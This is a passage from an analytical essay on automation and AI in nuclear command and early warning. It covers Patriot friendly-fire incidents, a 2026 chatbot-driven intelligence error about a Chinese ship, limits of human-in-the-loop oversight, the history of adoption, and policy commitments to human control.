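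In the first shooting, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew accepted the classification, which is close to a textbook case of automation bias.

The F-18 case is different because probably nobody decided to shoot. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radio interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but once a launcher was ready, the system fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found the F-18.

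Official inquiries emphasised different causes. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. It also criticised training that relied on "rote drills". Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) cited an Army briefing which found that electronic methods of identifying aircraft had "low reliability". SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success".

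*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on how the military buys and develops software. In another case it discusses, the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017, and the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Poor software development seems to explain the F-18 case better than automation bias alone. A more suspicious officer might have hesitated, but a better-designed system would not have started an attack when it was only ordered to get ready.

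After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Hawley says there was often too little time to get approval against a ballistic missile, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. This resembles the loss of confidence in Dietvorst's experiments, but it was not necessarily a trust gap. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot could have engaged, so the restriction protected friendly aircraft without preventing any missile intercepts, though it could have been disastrous in a large missile attack.

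### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

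According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were reportedly in the air and armed troops were preparing to board before officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

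The mistake concerned nuclear weapons and could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers. One source said that the episode "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear launch. The military did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

This error would have been harder to spot than a typical rule-based one. When a chip failed at NORAD in 1980, the false missile counts changed erratically and differed between command posts. The false report about the ship was presumably fluent and consistent, and looked like any other intelligence report. A machine had produced the wording and format that normally show that an analyst has weighed the evidence.

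An error in a chatbot's advice would be harder to trace than one in a rule-based system's, because a chatbot has no list of rules for an investigator to search. It can offer an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer. An analyst can also ask a chatbot anything, including questions on which nobody has tested it, whereas a rule-based system can answer only the questions its designers prepared it for.

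Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, says in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident and much harder to see the sources.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

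People have caught machines' mistakes. They rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and they stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. A fully automatic system might have acted each time, so taking people out would remove a safeguard that has worked.

But a person was also in the loop when the false report about the ship went out, and other people had to go back to the evidence to stop it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Keating gives an example from the war in Gaza. The magazine *+972* reported that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

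The protection a human in the loop provides depends on the share of wrong outputs the person rejects. Rejecting half of them halves the danger and rejecting 99 per cent cuts it a hundredfold, but a person who does either counts as a human in the loop. Having a human in the loop is therefore not always sufficient, and it can be sufficient in a particular arrangement only if the person is able to reject the system's advice.

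### What the person needs

Time is the most obvious requirement, and the hardest to provide under launch on warning. The officials who checked the report about the ship could delay the boarding to do so, but a president with less than ten minutes could not order a similar review. Even so, more time may not improve a decision if the person has no new information to examine.

People can make better use of the time if they have independent information to compare with the automated advice. The officers at the Pentagon in 1979 could see readings from the satellites and radars as well as NORAD's false display. The Patriot crews had unreliable means of identifying aircraft and little else to compare with the computer's classification. Skitka's results show that people may ignore accurate information even when it is on the same screen, so procedures should require them to consult it before they act.

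Officers also need authority to refuse automated advice, which the Strategic Air Command's duty officer lacked in June 1980. Formal permission is not enough if they expect to be punished for an unnecessary delay but not for following a mistaken display.

Training has to include the machine's failures. Hawley recommends giving crews difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its courses and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In later tests, crews made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic",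 and even good training wears off during such long quiet periods.

The F-18 case shows that control also requires knowing what the machine will do next. An officer who gives an order without knowing that it will fire a missile isn't in control, however much time and authority the officer has.

### Making human control operational

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. American air defence shows why such safeguards are needed. For about 20 years, its rules required "positive human control" without clearly defining it. Hawley says officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than having somebody at the controls.

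Agreements between rivals would be hard to enforce, since no state is likely to let foreign inspectors watch its officers handle a missile warning. Horowitz suggests less demanding measures, including talks on human involvement in early warning and an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. The agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, which could help them explain an accident before it led to fighting. It would do little to help an officer with five minutes to judge a warning. If it covered only machine learning, it would also leave out the rule-based systems behind most of the known false alarms.

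A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people in 2026, probably because of outdated data. Keating reports that Palantir, whose Maven software helped to coordinate that day's attacks, then changed the program to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This should catch some old data, but the check is not independent because the program is reviewing its own sources.

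A state could also test its own crews by copying Skitka's method. It could put occasional false warnings into exercises without telling the crews which ones were false, and record how many they rejected. If crews rejected all of 29 varied test warnings, the state could be 95 per cent confident that they would accept fewer than one in ten warnings of the same kind. That is still a high failure rate for nuclear weapons, and crews may be more suspicious when they know they are in an exercise. The tests would have to run on separate equipment, because simulated attacks have reached NORAD's live screens.

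## Why adoption has been slow

Nuclear forces adopted some kinds of automation almost as soon as engineers could build them, and others slowly or never. Adoption can be divided into four stages: a military can pay for research on a system, try it out, field it by installing it for daily use, or come to rely on it. A military relies on a system if people could not do the job in time without it.

| Function | Furthest stage known | When |
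|---|---|---|
| Steering ballistic missiles | Reliance | From the first long-range missiles of the 1950s |
| Directing interceptors against bombers | Reliance | From 1958, with SAGE |
| Turning sensor readings into missile tracks | Reliance | From about 1960 |
| Transmitting American launch orders | Fielding, with other routes as a backup | From the 1960s, with SACCS |
| Scoring the danger of an American attack | Regular use, with unclear influence | From 1979, with the KGB's VRYAN |
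| Planning conventional air missions with an expert system | Fielding | Late 1980s, with TEMPLAR |
| Deciding that an attack is real and ordering retaliation | Proposals in the United States, disputed in the Soviet Union | Perimeter, 1985 |

Adoption was slow mainly for expert systems and for judgements about an enemy. There is no public evidence that American officers ever relied on an expert system to decide whether a nuclear attack was real.

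*Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems* (Marsh, 1986), issued by a trade publisher in the middle of the expert-system boom, also reported that most such systems existed only as prototypes. It quoted an Army general who had said of AI in late 1985, "It hasn't done anything for us yet." The publisher sold newsletters to the industry and had reason to be optimistic, which makes its account of slow progress more believable. Intelligence agencies were further ahead. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was already distributing an AI system for analysts within the agency, and the CIA had set up a room with 12 workstations to find out what the technology could do.

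### Secrecy and changing labels

Adoption may look slower than it was because governments hide it. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, but the Western public did not learn of it until 1993. In the United States, too, official silence about AI does not show that it is not in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI, but also says that missile-warning systems rely on "rule-based AI".

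Another difficulty is that successful software tends to drop off any list of AI systems, the "AI effect" mentioned earlier. Agahi describes existing early-warning systems as using "semi-automated technologies", which sounds much less like AI, though the technology is the same. An engineer who added forty if-then rules to a warning program in 1985 might have called the result an expert system when applying for research funding and a software update when installing it.

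Many small rule-based programs could have gone uncounted because they were relabelled. A large expert system that advised commanders on an enemy's intentions is less likely to have been missed this way, because the officers using it would have needed training, manuals and exercises, and some would probably have mentioned it after retiring. Secrecy could hide such a system for a decade or two, as it hid Perimeter for eight years, but one built in the 1980s would now be about forty years old.

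### No attack to test against

The most common explanation is that there has been no real nuclear attack to learn from, and this fits the table well. Militaries came to rely on functions that engineers could test realistically, which did not include judging intent.

But the KGB adopted VRYAN without a test of this kind, and the Politburo reportedly read its results every month. The lack of a test gives careful organisations a reason to refuse a system, but a government that is frightened enough, or sufficiently impressed by numbers, may use a model that nobody can check.

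Engineers do not always need to test a complete system under the conditions it was built for, provided they can check the parts of its task separately. Nobody has ever sent a launch order during a nuclear war, yet the United States fielded SACCS because engineers could send practice messages through it every day and check that they arrived intact. Sending a launch order can be broken down into encryption, transmission and receipt, but nobody has shown how to break down a judgement about whether an adversary would really start a war this week.

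### Writing rules and keeping them up to date

Expert systems also needed a great deal of labour, even after they were built. Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center complained, in a newsletter that Marsh quotes, that a system could not handle new information, however similar to the old, unless someone told it how. Experts and knowledge engineers therefore had to update it continuously, which he thought "unacceptable" in a rapidly changing world. A nuclear warning system might have needed more rules for every new Soviet missile, exercise pattern or satellite orbit.

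Commercial tools for building expert systems helped less than their sellers implied. Robert McArthur of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little said that his firm had worked on a dozen or more expert systems and that no tool had been enough by itself to produce a useful one. The tools could represent facts and rules, but programmers still had to write the parts that handled input, output and the order of work. He also warned that "real-time" expert systems were "real hard" to develop, and missile warning has to work in real time.

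Expert systems were expensive for a company, but a nuclear power could afford them. New researchers with doctorates earned $75,000 to $85,000 a year, and support for one specialised AI computer could cost $20,000 to $30,000. The $16 million that NORAD spent on a separate test site after its false alarms would have paid 200 such researchers for a year. The KGB had enough staff to keep VRYAN's data current, and by 1986, according to Marsh, the American warning centre already depended on 20 to 30 million lines of ordinary code, which also needed people to write and maintain it.

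The labour that expert systems require explains why prototypes such as TATR, which small teams built for busy headquarters, went no further, but not why a superpower would decline to build a system it badly wanted.

### Nuclear safety certification

Specialists must certify any equipment that might affect the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon before the US military can use it. Their standards require positive measures to keep the weapon secure and to prevent it from exploding in an accident, being launched inadvertently, or being deliberately armed or launched without a valid order. Software that could affect any of these protections needs its own analysis, and changing it later can require another review. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the approach as "leaving no margin for error".

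This favours programs that stay the same. The main attraction of expert systems was that specialists could keep adding rules, but each new rule might affect others. A rule base that depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible combinations of them. A computer can list them all and mark the contradictions in moments, but an expert who spent one minute judging whether each conclusion was right would need about two years of continuous work. Adding one more condition would double the work.

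John Darrah, chief scientist of Air Force Space Command, told an interviewer that engineers would need new techniques to certify AI for warning operations. He did not describe an existing procedure that AI had failed.

Certification cannot fully explain the slow adoption. In one respect, it should have helped expert systems. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is "transparent, predictable, and verifiable", and they list expert systems among those that always give the same output for the same input. Certification also matters little for programs that cannot arm or launch anything. TATR only recommended airfields to attack with conventional weapons, yet it never got beyond a prototype.

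### Floppy disks and procurement

SACCS, the network that relays launch orders, became a famous example of old equipment in nuclear command. GAO's *Legacy Systems* (2016) listed it among the ten oldest computer systems or investments reported by 12 federal agencies. It ran on an IBM Series/1 and used eight-inch floppy disks that held 80 kilobytes each. The Pentagon gave the system's age as 53 years, which would put its start in 1963. IBM did not introduce the Series/1 until 1976, so that age must refer to an earlier version of the network.

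A Pentagon spokeswoman told reporters that the system remained in use "because, in short, it still works", according to International Business Times. But GAO noted that replacement parts were hard to find, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*.

The Pentagon planned to update the storage and the terminals by the end of September 2017, but the floppy disks stayed in use until June 2019. The Air Force then replaced them with what the unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution" (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*). The change became public that October. Rossi defended the age of the rest of the system, telling reporters, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019).

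Only the storage had changed. While Rossi was still in command, Oakes reported in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that the IBM computer at the centre of the network had run continuously in the same place for more than 40 years. The Air Force was building a new data centre for it in Nebraska as a step towards modernising the system, and planned to replace the network's components with a message system developed for the Navy.

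Nuclear command's old computers did not rule out AI. A rule written in 150 characters takes up 150 bytes, so one of its floppy disks could have stored about 500 rules, as many as MYCIN had. The reasoning program would have needed more memory, but the military could have run it on a separate machine. When the Air Force wanted automated air defence badly enough, it paid for SAGE's enormous computers.

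Pentagon procurement is probably a greater obstacle to adoption than the equipment itself. Michael Crone and David Hall, two industry researchers whose paper Marsh summarises, blamed a gap between what the government expected of expert systems and what it received. They proposed separate contracts for proving a concept and for building the system, so that the government could stop after the first. They also wanted monthly meetings without the usual "dog-and-pony-show" presentations.

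Responsibility for nuclear command is still divided. Strategic Command has a centre that sets requirements and engineering standards for the whole enterprise, but the Air Force, the Navy and the defence agencies buy and run the systems. Richard Correll, then nominated to lead Strategic Command, described this arrangement in his 2025 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. If the centre and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go up to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Correll did not want to give the centre even limited power to buy systems. A tool that uses data from several services' equipment would therefore need several organisations to agree.

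This explanation does not fit NORAD's Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner describe it as a tool that combines data, previously held in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD was using it by 2021, while the Series/1 was still running. New software can be adopted quickly if it takes data from the old systems without replacing them.

### Cautious organisations

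Darrah told his interviewer that Space Command would be "very cautious" about introducing AI into missile warning and attack assessment. He said officers did these jobs mostly by recognising patterns, which the human brain still did best. He wanted "to be slow in leaping to mechanize" because it would be easy to underestimate what the mind was doing.

He was speaking about six years after NORAD's false alarms, which may have influenced him, though he did not mention them in the published interview. His reason was that he thought people were better at the task. That was probably true in 1986, and it would have been a good reason for any organisation to wait.

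General reluctance in the armed forces is a weak explanation for slow adoption, because they have embraced automation in other cases. The Air Force pressed ahead with SAGE, and Army crews used Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 against instructions. Some military caution is less reasoned, however, as the Army's resistance to SAGE showed.

Doubts about the SAGE simulations also faded, which suggests that people become less cautious when they have evidence. Much of what looks like a separate cultural obstacle in nuclear warning may be a response to the lack of tests.

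### Little to gain from speed

A country that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has little need for a machine that launches faster. The United States deploys about 400 warheads on land-based missiles and roughly 1,000 on submarines. If an attack destroyed every silo and half the submarine force, about 500 warheads would remain.

A president can already launch the 400 warheads in silos on warning, so an automatic system would help only if the president was dead, out of reach or too slow. If that happened in one attack out of four, the system would save 100 warheads on average, adding a fifth to the 500 that would survive anyway. But the country would face the risk of a mistaken launch every day.

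The superpowers' choices fit this reasoning. Soviet leaders had more reason to fear a disarming strike and built Perimeter, while the United States never connected its rocket relay to an automatic trigger. North Korea, whose leadership and small arsenal are more exposed than either superpower's, passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. This wording may refer to standing orders for officers, since the law does not describe a machine.

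There is no sign that China built a system for automatic retaliation, though by this argument it should have been more eager for one than any other country. In the 1980s and 1990s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. They stood in fixed positions, took a long time to fuel and had no serious early-warning system to protect them. China's leaders seem to have thought that an opponent's uncertainty about destroying every missile was enough to deter an attack.

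The argument also applies only to launching. Even a state whose submarines were perfectly safe from attack would benefit from fewer false alarms, so a secure second strike is no reason to reject a good advisory system.

### Autopilots and nuclear reactors

High stakes alone do not prevent the adoption of rule-based automation. An airliner carrying passengers touched down automatically in June 1965, and autopilots now fly most of nearly every long flight. Nuclear power plants have systems that shut down the reactor when instrument readings cross fixed limits, without waiting for an operator.

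Aviation also weakens the claim that people will not trust a machine whose failure rate they cannot test. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to reach that total, so engineers calculate the rate instead of testing it directly. They measure how often each part fails, install several independent copies, and work out how often all of them would fail together. The calculation depends on the copies failing independently, an assumption that is also the weak point of dual phenomenology.

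Aviation became as safe as it is partly by learning from fatal accidents, with tens of millions of flights a year to learn from. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. Nuclear command cannot learn this way, because nobody could ground the world's nuclear missiles after a mistaken launch and then correct the software.

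Reactors also differ from nuclear forces in having a safe state, shutdown, to fall back on. A common design has four independent channels of instruments and shuts the reactor down if any two of them report danger. Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real emergency. The chance of an unnecessary shutdown is then about 6 in 10,000, and the chance of missing an emergency is about 4 in a million. Designers can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed emergencies because an unnecessary shutdown costs only money.

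Nuclear command is harder to automate than a reactor's safety systems because nobody can specify the right response in advance. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut itself down within seconds and emergency pumps started automatically. Operators who misunderstood their instruments then cut back the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted. Leaving the automatic system alone would have been better, because its designers could specify in advance what a reactor short of water needs. When a government sees five missiles on a screen, neither waiting nor firing is safe in every case.

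Regulators have been slow to accept new software even in nuclear power plants. Around 1990, Canada's regulator delayed the licence of the Darlington plant while engineers checked the programs that would shut down its reactors. Those programs had a far simpler task than judging an attack.

The comparison suggests that adoption has been slow in nuclear warning and launch decisions mainly because realistic tests are lacking and no benefit is large enough to justify risking an irreversible mistake. Aviation overcame demanding certification, laborious programming and cautious organisations once it had plenty of evidence and an obvious benefit. In conventional planning, where a mistake was recoverable, labour and procurement seem to have mattered more.

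### Modernisation in late 2026

The United States is replacing its nuclear weapons and their command systems at the same time. In written testimony to the House in April 2026, the Air Force described a single programme covering missiles, aircraft, command and communications (Gebara, 2026). The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the estimated cost of the command systems at $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year.

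One of the largest items is a $13 billion fleet of aircraft from which leaders could direct a war if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. A contractor in Ohio is converting four Boeing 747s, but the Air Force does not expect the first to reach its base in Nebraska until the early 2030s. Correll told senators that the whole effort would take decades. Old and new equipment will have to work together for much of that time.

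Hays, a space-policy specialist and former Pentagon adviser, stresses that many parts of the command system began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital. Digital systems are faster and easier to connect, but they also give hackers more ways in, so Rossi's argument for old computers will no longer apply. Adding AI also becomes much easier once sensor and communications data are in modern formats.

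U.S. Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, says it is moving old systems to modern computing equipment. Its statements about AI describe a purpose more than specific uses. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, wrote that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for more data scientists and wrote of "opportunities" to bring AI into the nuclear systems, which suggests much of the work had not yet been done. At the command's 2026 symposium, its current commander, Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks under way, Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

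Mishra and Reiner say that the AI in nuclear command today does narrow supporting jobs, such as detecting and monitoring objects, translating, predicting when equipment will fail and training operators. For most of these jobs, someone can check the result against what actually happened, a condition that also favoured automation in the 1950s.

### What governments have promised

Political commitments to human control are now the most visible restraint on nuclear automation. Most were made too recently to explain why adoption was slow in the 1980s, and they differ in what they cover.

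In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. They described this as consistent with "long-standing policy", so by their own account they were writing down an existing practice. The paper is a political declaration with no means of verification, and any of the three governments could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

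President Biden and President Xi reached a narrower understanding when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign an agreement, and their statement does not cover warning, advice or anything else that comes before a decision.

A month later Congress provided, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted by Hays. The section mentions the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

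| Commitment | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying it out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered, as "informing" | Covered | Covered | Political only |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned | Political only |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Not mentioned directly | Assumes that the president decides | Covered | A statement of policy in an act of Congress |

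Section 1638 is a weak law. Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, using "should not" instead of "shall not", and it sets no penalty and does not cut off funding for a system that violates it. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on a system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

Strategic Command's pledge to keep a human "in the loop" is broader than the statute because it covers informing a president's decision as well as executing it. Cotton added in his 2025 statement that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Biden administration adopted this policy, and Cotton repeated it after Donald Trump returned to office, so it survived at least one change of president. A later administration could still drop it without asking Congress.

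None of these texts defines human control. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds would arguably satisfy all of them.

### Russia and China

Russia has made no public promise comparable to those of the other four governments. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Under the doctrine, Russia might use them if it receives reliable data about a large attack from the air or space. This keeps launch on warning available, so the quality of the warning software is important. How that software works is not public, and the earlier doubts about Perimeter remain.

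China's position has changed more. It has built hundreds of new silos and is adding warning satellites and large radars. The Pentagon has reported for several years that Beijing wants part of its force to be able to launch on warning, which would be a sharp break with its old practice of waiting until after an attack to retaliate. To handle a warning in minutes, China would need to automate much of its sensor data processing, whether or not it automates the launch decision. Xi's understanding with Biden would permit all of this processing, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

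Outsiders can see both countries' silos and satellites but not their software, so intelligence about automation tends to come from defectors, retired officers and official boasts, as it did with VRYAN and Perimeter.

### Language models and the old obstacles

Language models have removed much of the labour that slowed the adoption of expert systems. They take in ordinary text, so nobody has to interview a planner for months and turn the answers into rules. A model can also write rules for a conventional expert system and revise them when an adversary changes its forces, so McCown's complaint about constant upkeep would apply much less today.

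Obsolete hardware is becoming less of an obstacle as modernisation proceeds, and the organisations are less cautious than they were. Cotton argued in October 2024 that "advanced AI" would give his command an advantage in making decisions and strengthen deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* reports that he also called for "a human decision in the loop" in the same speech. Darrah, who had similar responsibilities, had thought that people did the work better. Cotton's argument for keeping people involved was about authority, so it would hold even if the machine were more accurate.

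The lack of a real attack to test against remains as great an obstacle as before. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear war, but all of it is history, theory, exercises and fiction. Their answers about an enemy's intentions may be more fluent, and sometimes more insightful, than VRYAN's score, but no one can measure how often they are right. The balance of gain and risk for an automatic launch also stays much the same as long as submarines remain hard to find.

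Equipment that carries a launch order must still be certified, and a language model would be very hard to certify because its output may vary from one run to the next and its possible inputs include any sentence a person could type. But this requirement does not cover software outside the certified system. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was not part of nuclear command, but intelligence reports like the one it helped to write can reach the people who advise a president during a crisis.

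Only the promises about human control that include "informing" a decision apply this early in the process, and even those would be met if a person merely forwarded the report. A more useful rule would require analysts to mark which parts of a report a model wrote and to attach the original intelligence. An officer in a warning conference could then check that intelligence, as the duty officers of 1979 checked the satellites.

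## Whether automation makes nuclear war more or less likely

Automation could make nuclear war less likely even if humans make every decision. Horowitz and colleagues list many dangers, but they also think well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, reduce false alarms and keep communications working under attack. Leaders with those advantages would have less reason to strike early. Whether leaders gain these advantages depends on how their state uses each improvement.

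### More time to decide

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives the usual argument that software recognises patterns faster than people do, so leaders would have longer to decide and to calm the situation. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely on intuition, and that a few extra minutes could let them think more carefully.

Software can shorten the time it takes to check a warning, but it cannot bring a missile within a radar's view any sooner or shorten the calls between officers and the president. In November 1979, officers took about six minutes to judge NORAD's display false. A program that compared the display with the sensor readings could have reported the mismatch in seconds.

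In an invented example, a leader has five minutes to decide, and officers have a 20 per cent chance each minute of finding the fault behind a false alarm. They will fail to find it in time in 33 per cent of cases. If a new machine gives them three more minutes, this falls to 17 per cent. But if they trust the machine and search less hard, and their chance drops to 10 per cent a minute, they will fail in 43 per cent of cases even with eight minutes.

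A military can also use the minutes saved to plan for a faster launch, as China might. Its old practice was to wait until after an attack to respond. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* concludes that the move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI on warning data. If it did so, fast processing would have helped replace a decision made over hours or days with one made in minutes.

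Some of the speed may come from removing safeguards. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a November 2025 item from China's National Defence University that praised the head of a missile-force research office for removing security measures that slowed command.

SIPRI (2025) warns that AI in conventional forces may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that unexplained software recommendations may bias leaders towards acting. The argument about time is therefore strongest for a state that already plans to launch on warning and changes nothing else.

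### Fewer false alarms

Automatic checks can reduce false alarms, especially if they look for faulty equipment and stray test data. But a state can use better sensors either to raise fewer false alarms or to miss fewer attacks, and whoever sets the alarm threshold makes that choice.

Suppose a computer gives every detection a score, and the scores for harmless events and for real attacks each follow a bell curve. Better sensors widen the gap between the peaks from four standard deviations to five. The table shows the results for different thresholds.

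| Sensors and threshold | False alarms per 100,000 harmless events | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old sensors | 135 | 16% |
| Better sensors, set to reduce false alarms | 3 | 16% |
| Better sensors, set to miss fewer attacks | 135 | 2% |
| Better sensors, set to miss almost nothing | 2,275 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the state has improved its sensors and has 17 times as many false alarms as before.

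### Links that survive an attack

A leader who trusts the communications system to deliver an order after an attack has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Horowitz and colleagues suggest networks that repair themselves when an enemy jams or destroys part of them, and long-endurance drones that could replace lost satellites.

The same links would carry a mistaken order, but tougher links add little to this danger, because in a false alarm the existing links are undamaged and would deliver the order anyway. Faster links are more of a problem. If sending an order takes ten seconds instead of a minute, the leader can decide 50 seconds later and still launch at the same moment. If the leader decides at the same time as before, the missiles leave 50 seconds sooner, and anyone who notices the mistake has less time to stop the launch.

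More automation also gives hackers more to attack. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing, data links and networked command systems before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning and adds vulnerabilities. Even so, tougher links are the most convincing part of the argument that automation is stabilising, because they help a leader who chooses to wait.

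### Whether insecure states take bigger risks

Horowitz and colleagues proposed in 2019 that states less sure of their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack would be more willing to accept risky automation. A government that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in a first strike may accept some risk of a mistaken launch, while one with safe submarines has little to gain from taking that risk. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that fear of being left behind may push a state towards launch on warning.

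In 2026 Horowitz restated the claim as one about probability, other things being equal. He added that the type of government, the pace of technical progress and assumptions about accidents matter.

It would count against the claim if secure states often built risky automation, if insecure states refused it when they could have had it, or if a state took more risks as its confidence grew. An observer also has to judge a state's confidence from something other than its automation, or the argument becomes circular.

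The Soviet case mostly fits the claim by Horowitz and colleagues. Soviet leaders feared a disarming strike in the early 1980s, put their warning satellites into service before they were fully ready, and deployed Perimeter in 1985. But they had ordered work on Perimeter in 1974, when relations with Washington were better, and they probably rejected a machine that could launch by itself. The case is also hardly an independent test of the claim, since Horowitz and colleagues discuss Perimeter in the same paper.

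The United States, which has missile submarines, also fits this pattern in most respects. It never connected its rocket relay to an automatic trigger. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop." Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that at the Pentagon, putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

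But the United States has safe submarines and still has not given up the option of launching on warning. An article in War on the Rocks criticised one Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, for assuming a danger of surprise attack without comparing it with the added risk of an inappropriate launch. If that is right, even a secure state may not weigh the risks as the claim supposes. Automation was also only one of the available remedies for insecurity. When Americans worried about their second strike in the late 1950s, Eisenhower gave officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the Navy built missile submarines.

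These two cases also cannot separate the effect of insecurity from that of the type of government, because the Soviet Union was both insecure and autocratic. Horowitz notes that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines for that reason alone. China is a more useful test. It was also autocratic, but it apparently did not automate retaliation even when its arsenal was small and exposed. This counts against the claim, although China may have lacked the necessary technology.

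It is also hard to explain why China is building the equipment to launch on warning while its arsenal is growing and becoming harder to destroy. Its leaders may feel less secure despite the larger arsenal. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that Chinese authors writing between 2017 and 2022 increasingly worried that new military technology was undermining the balance that had let China manage with a small force. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report that expressed concern that AI would help the United States track mobile missile launchers.

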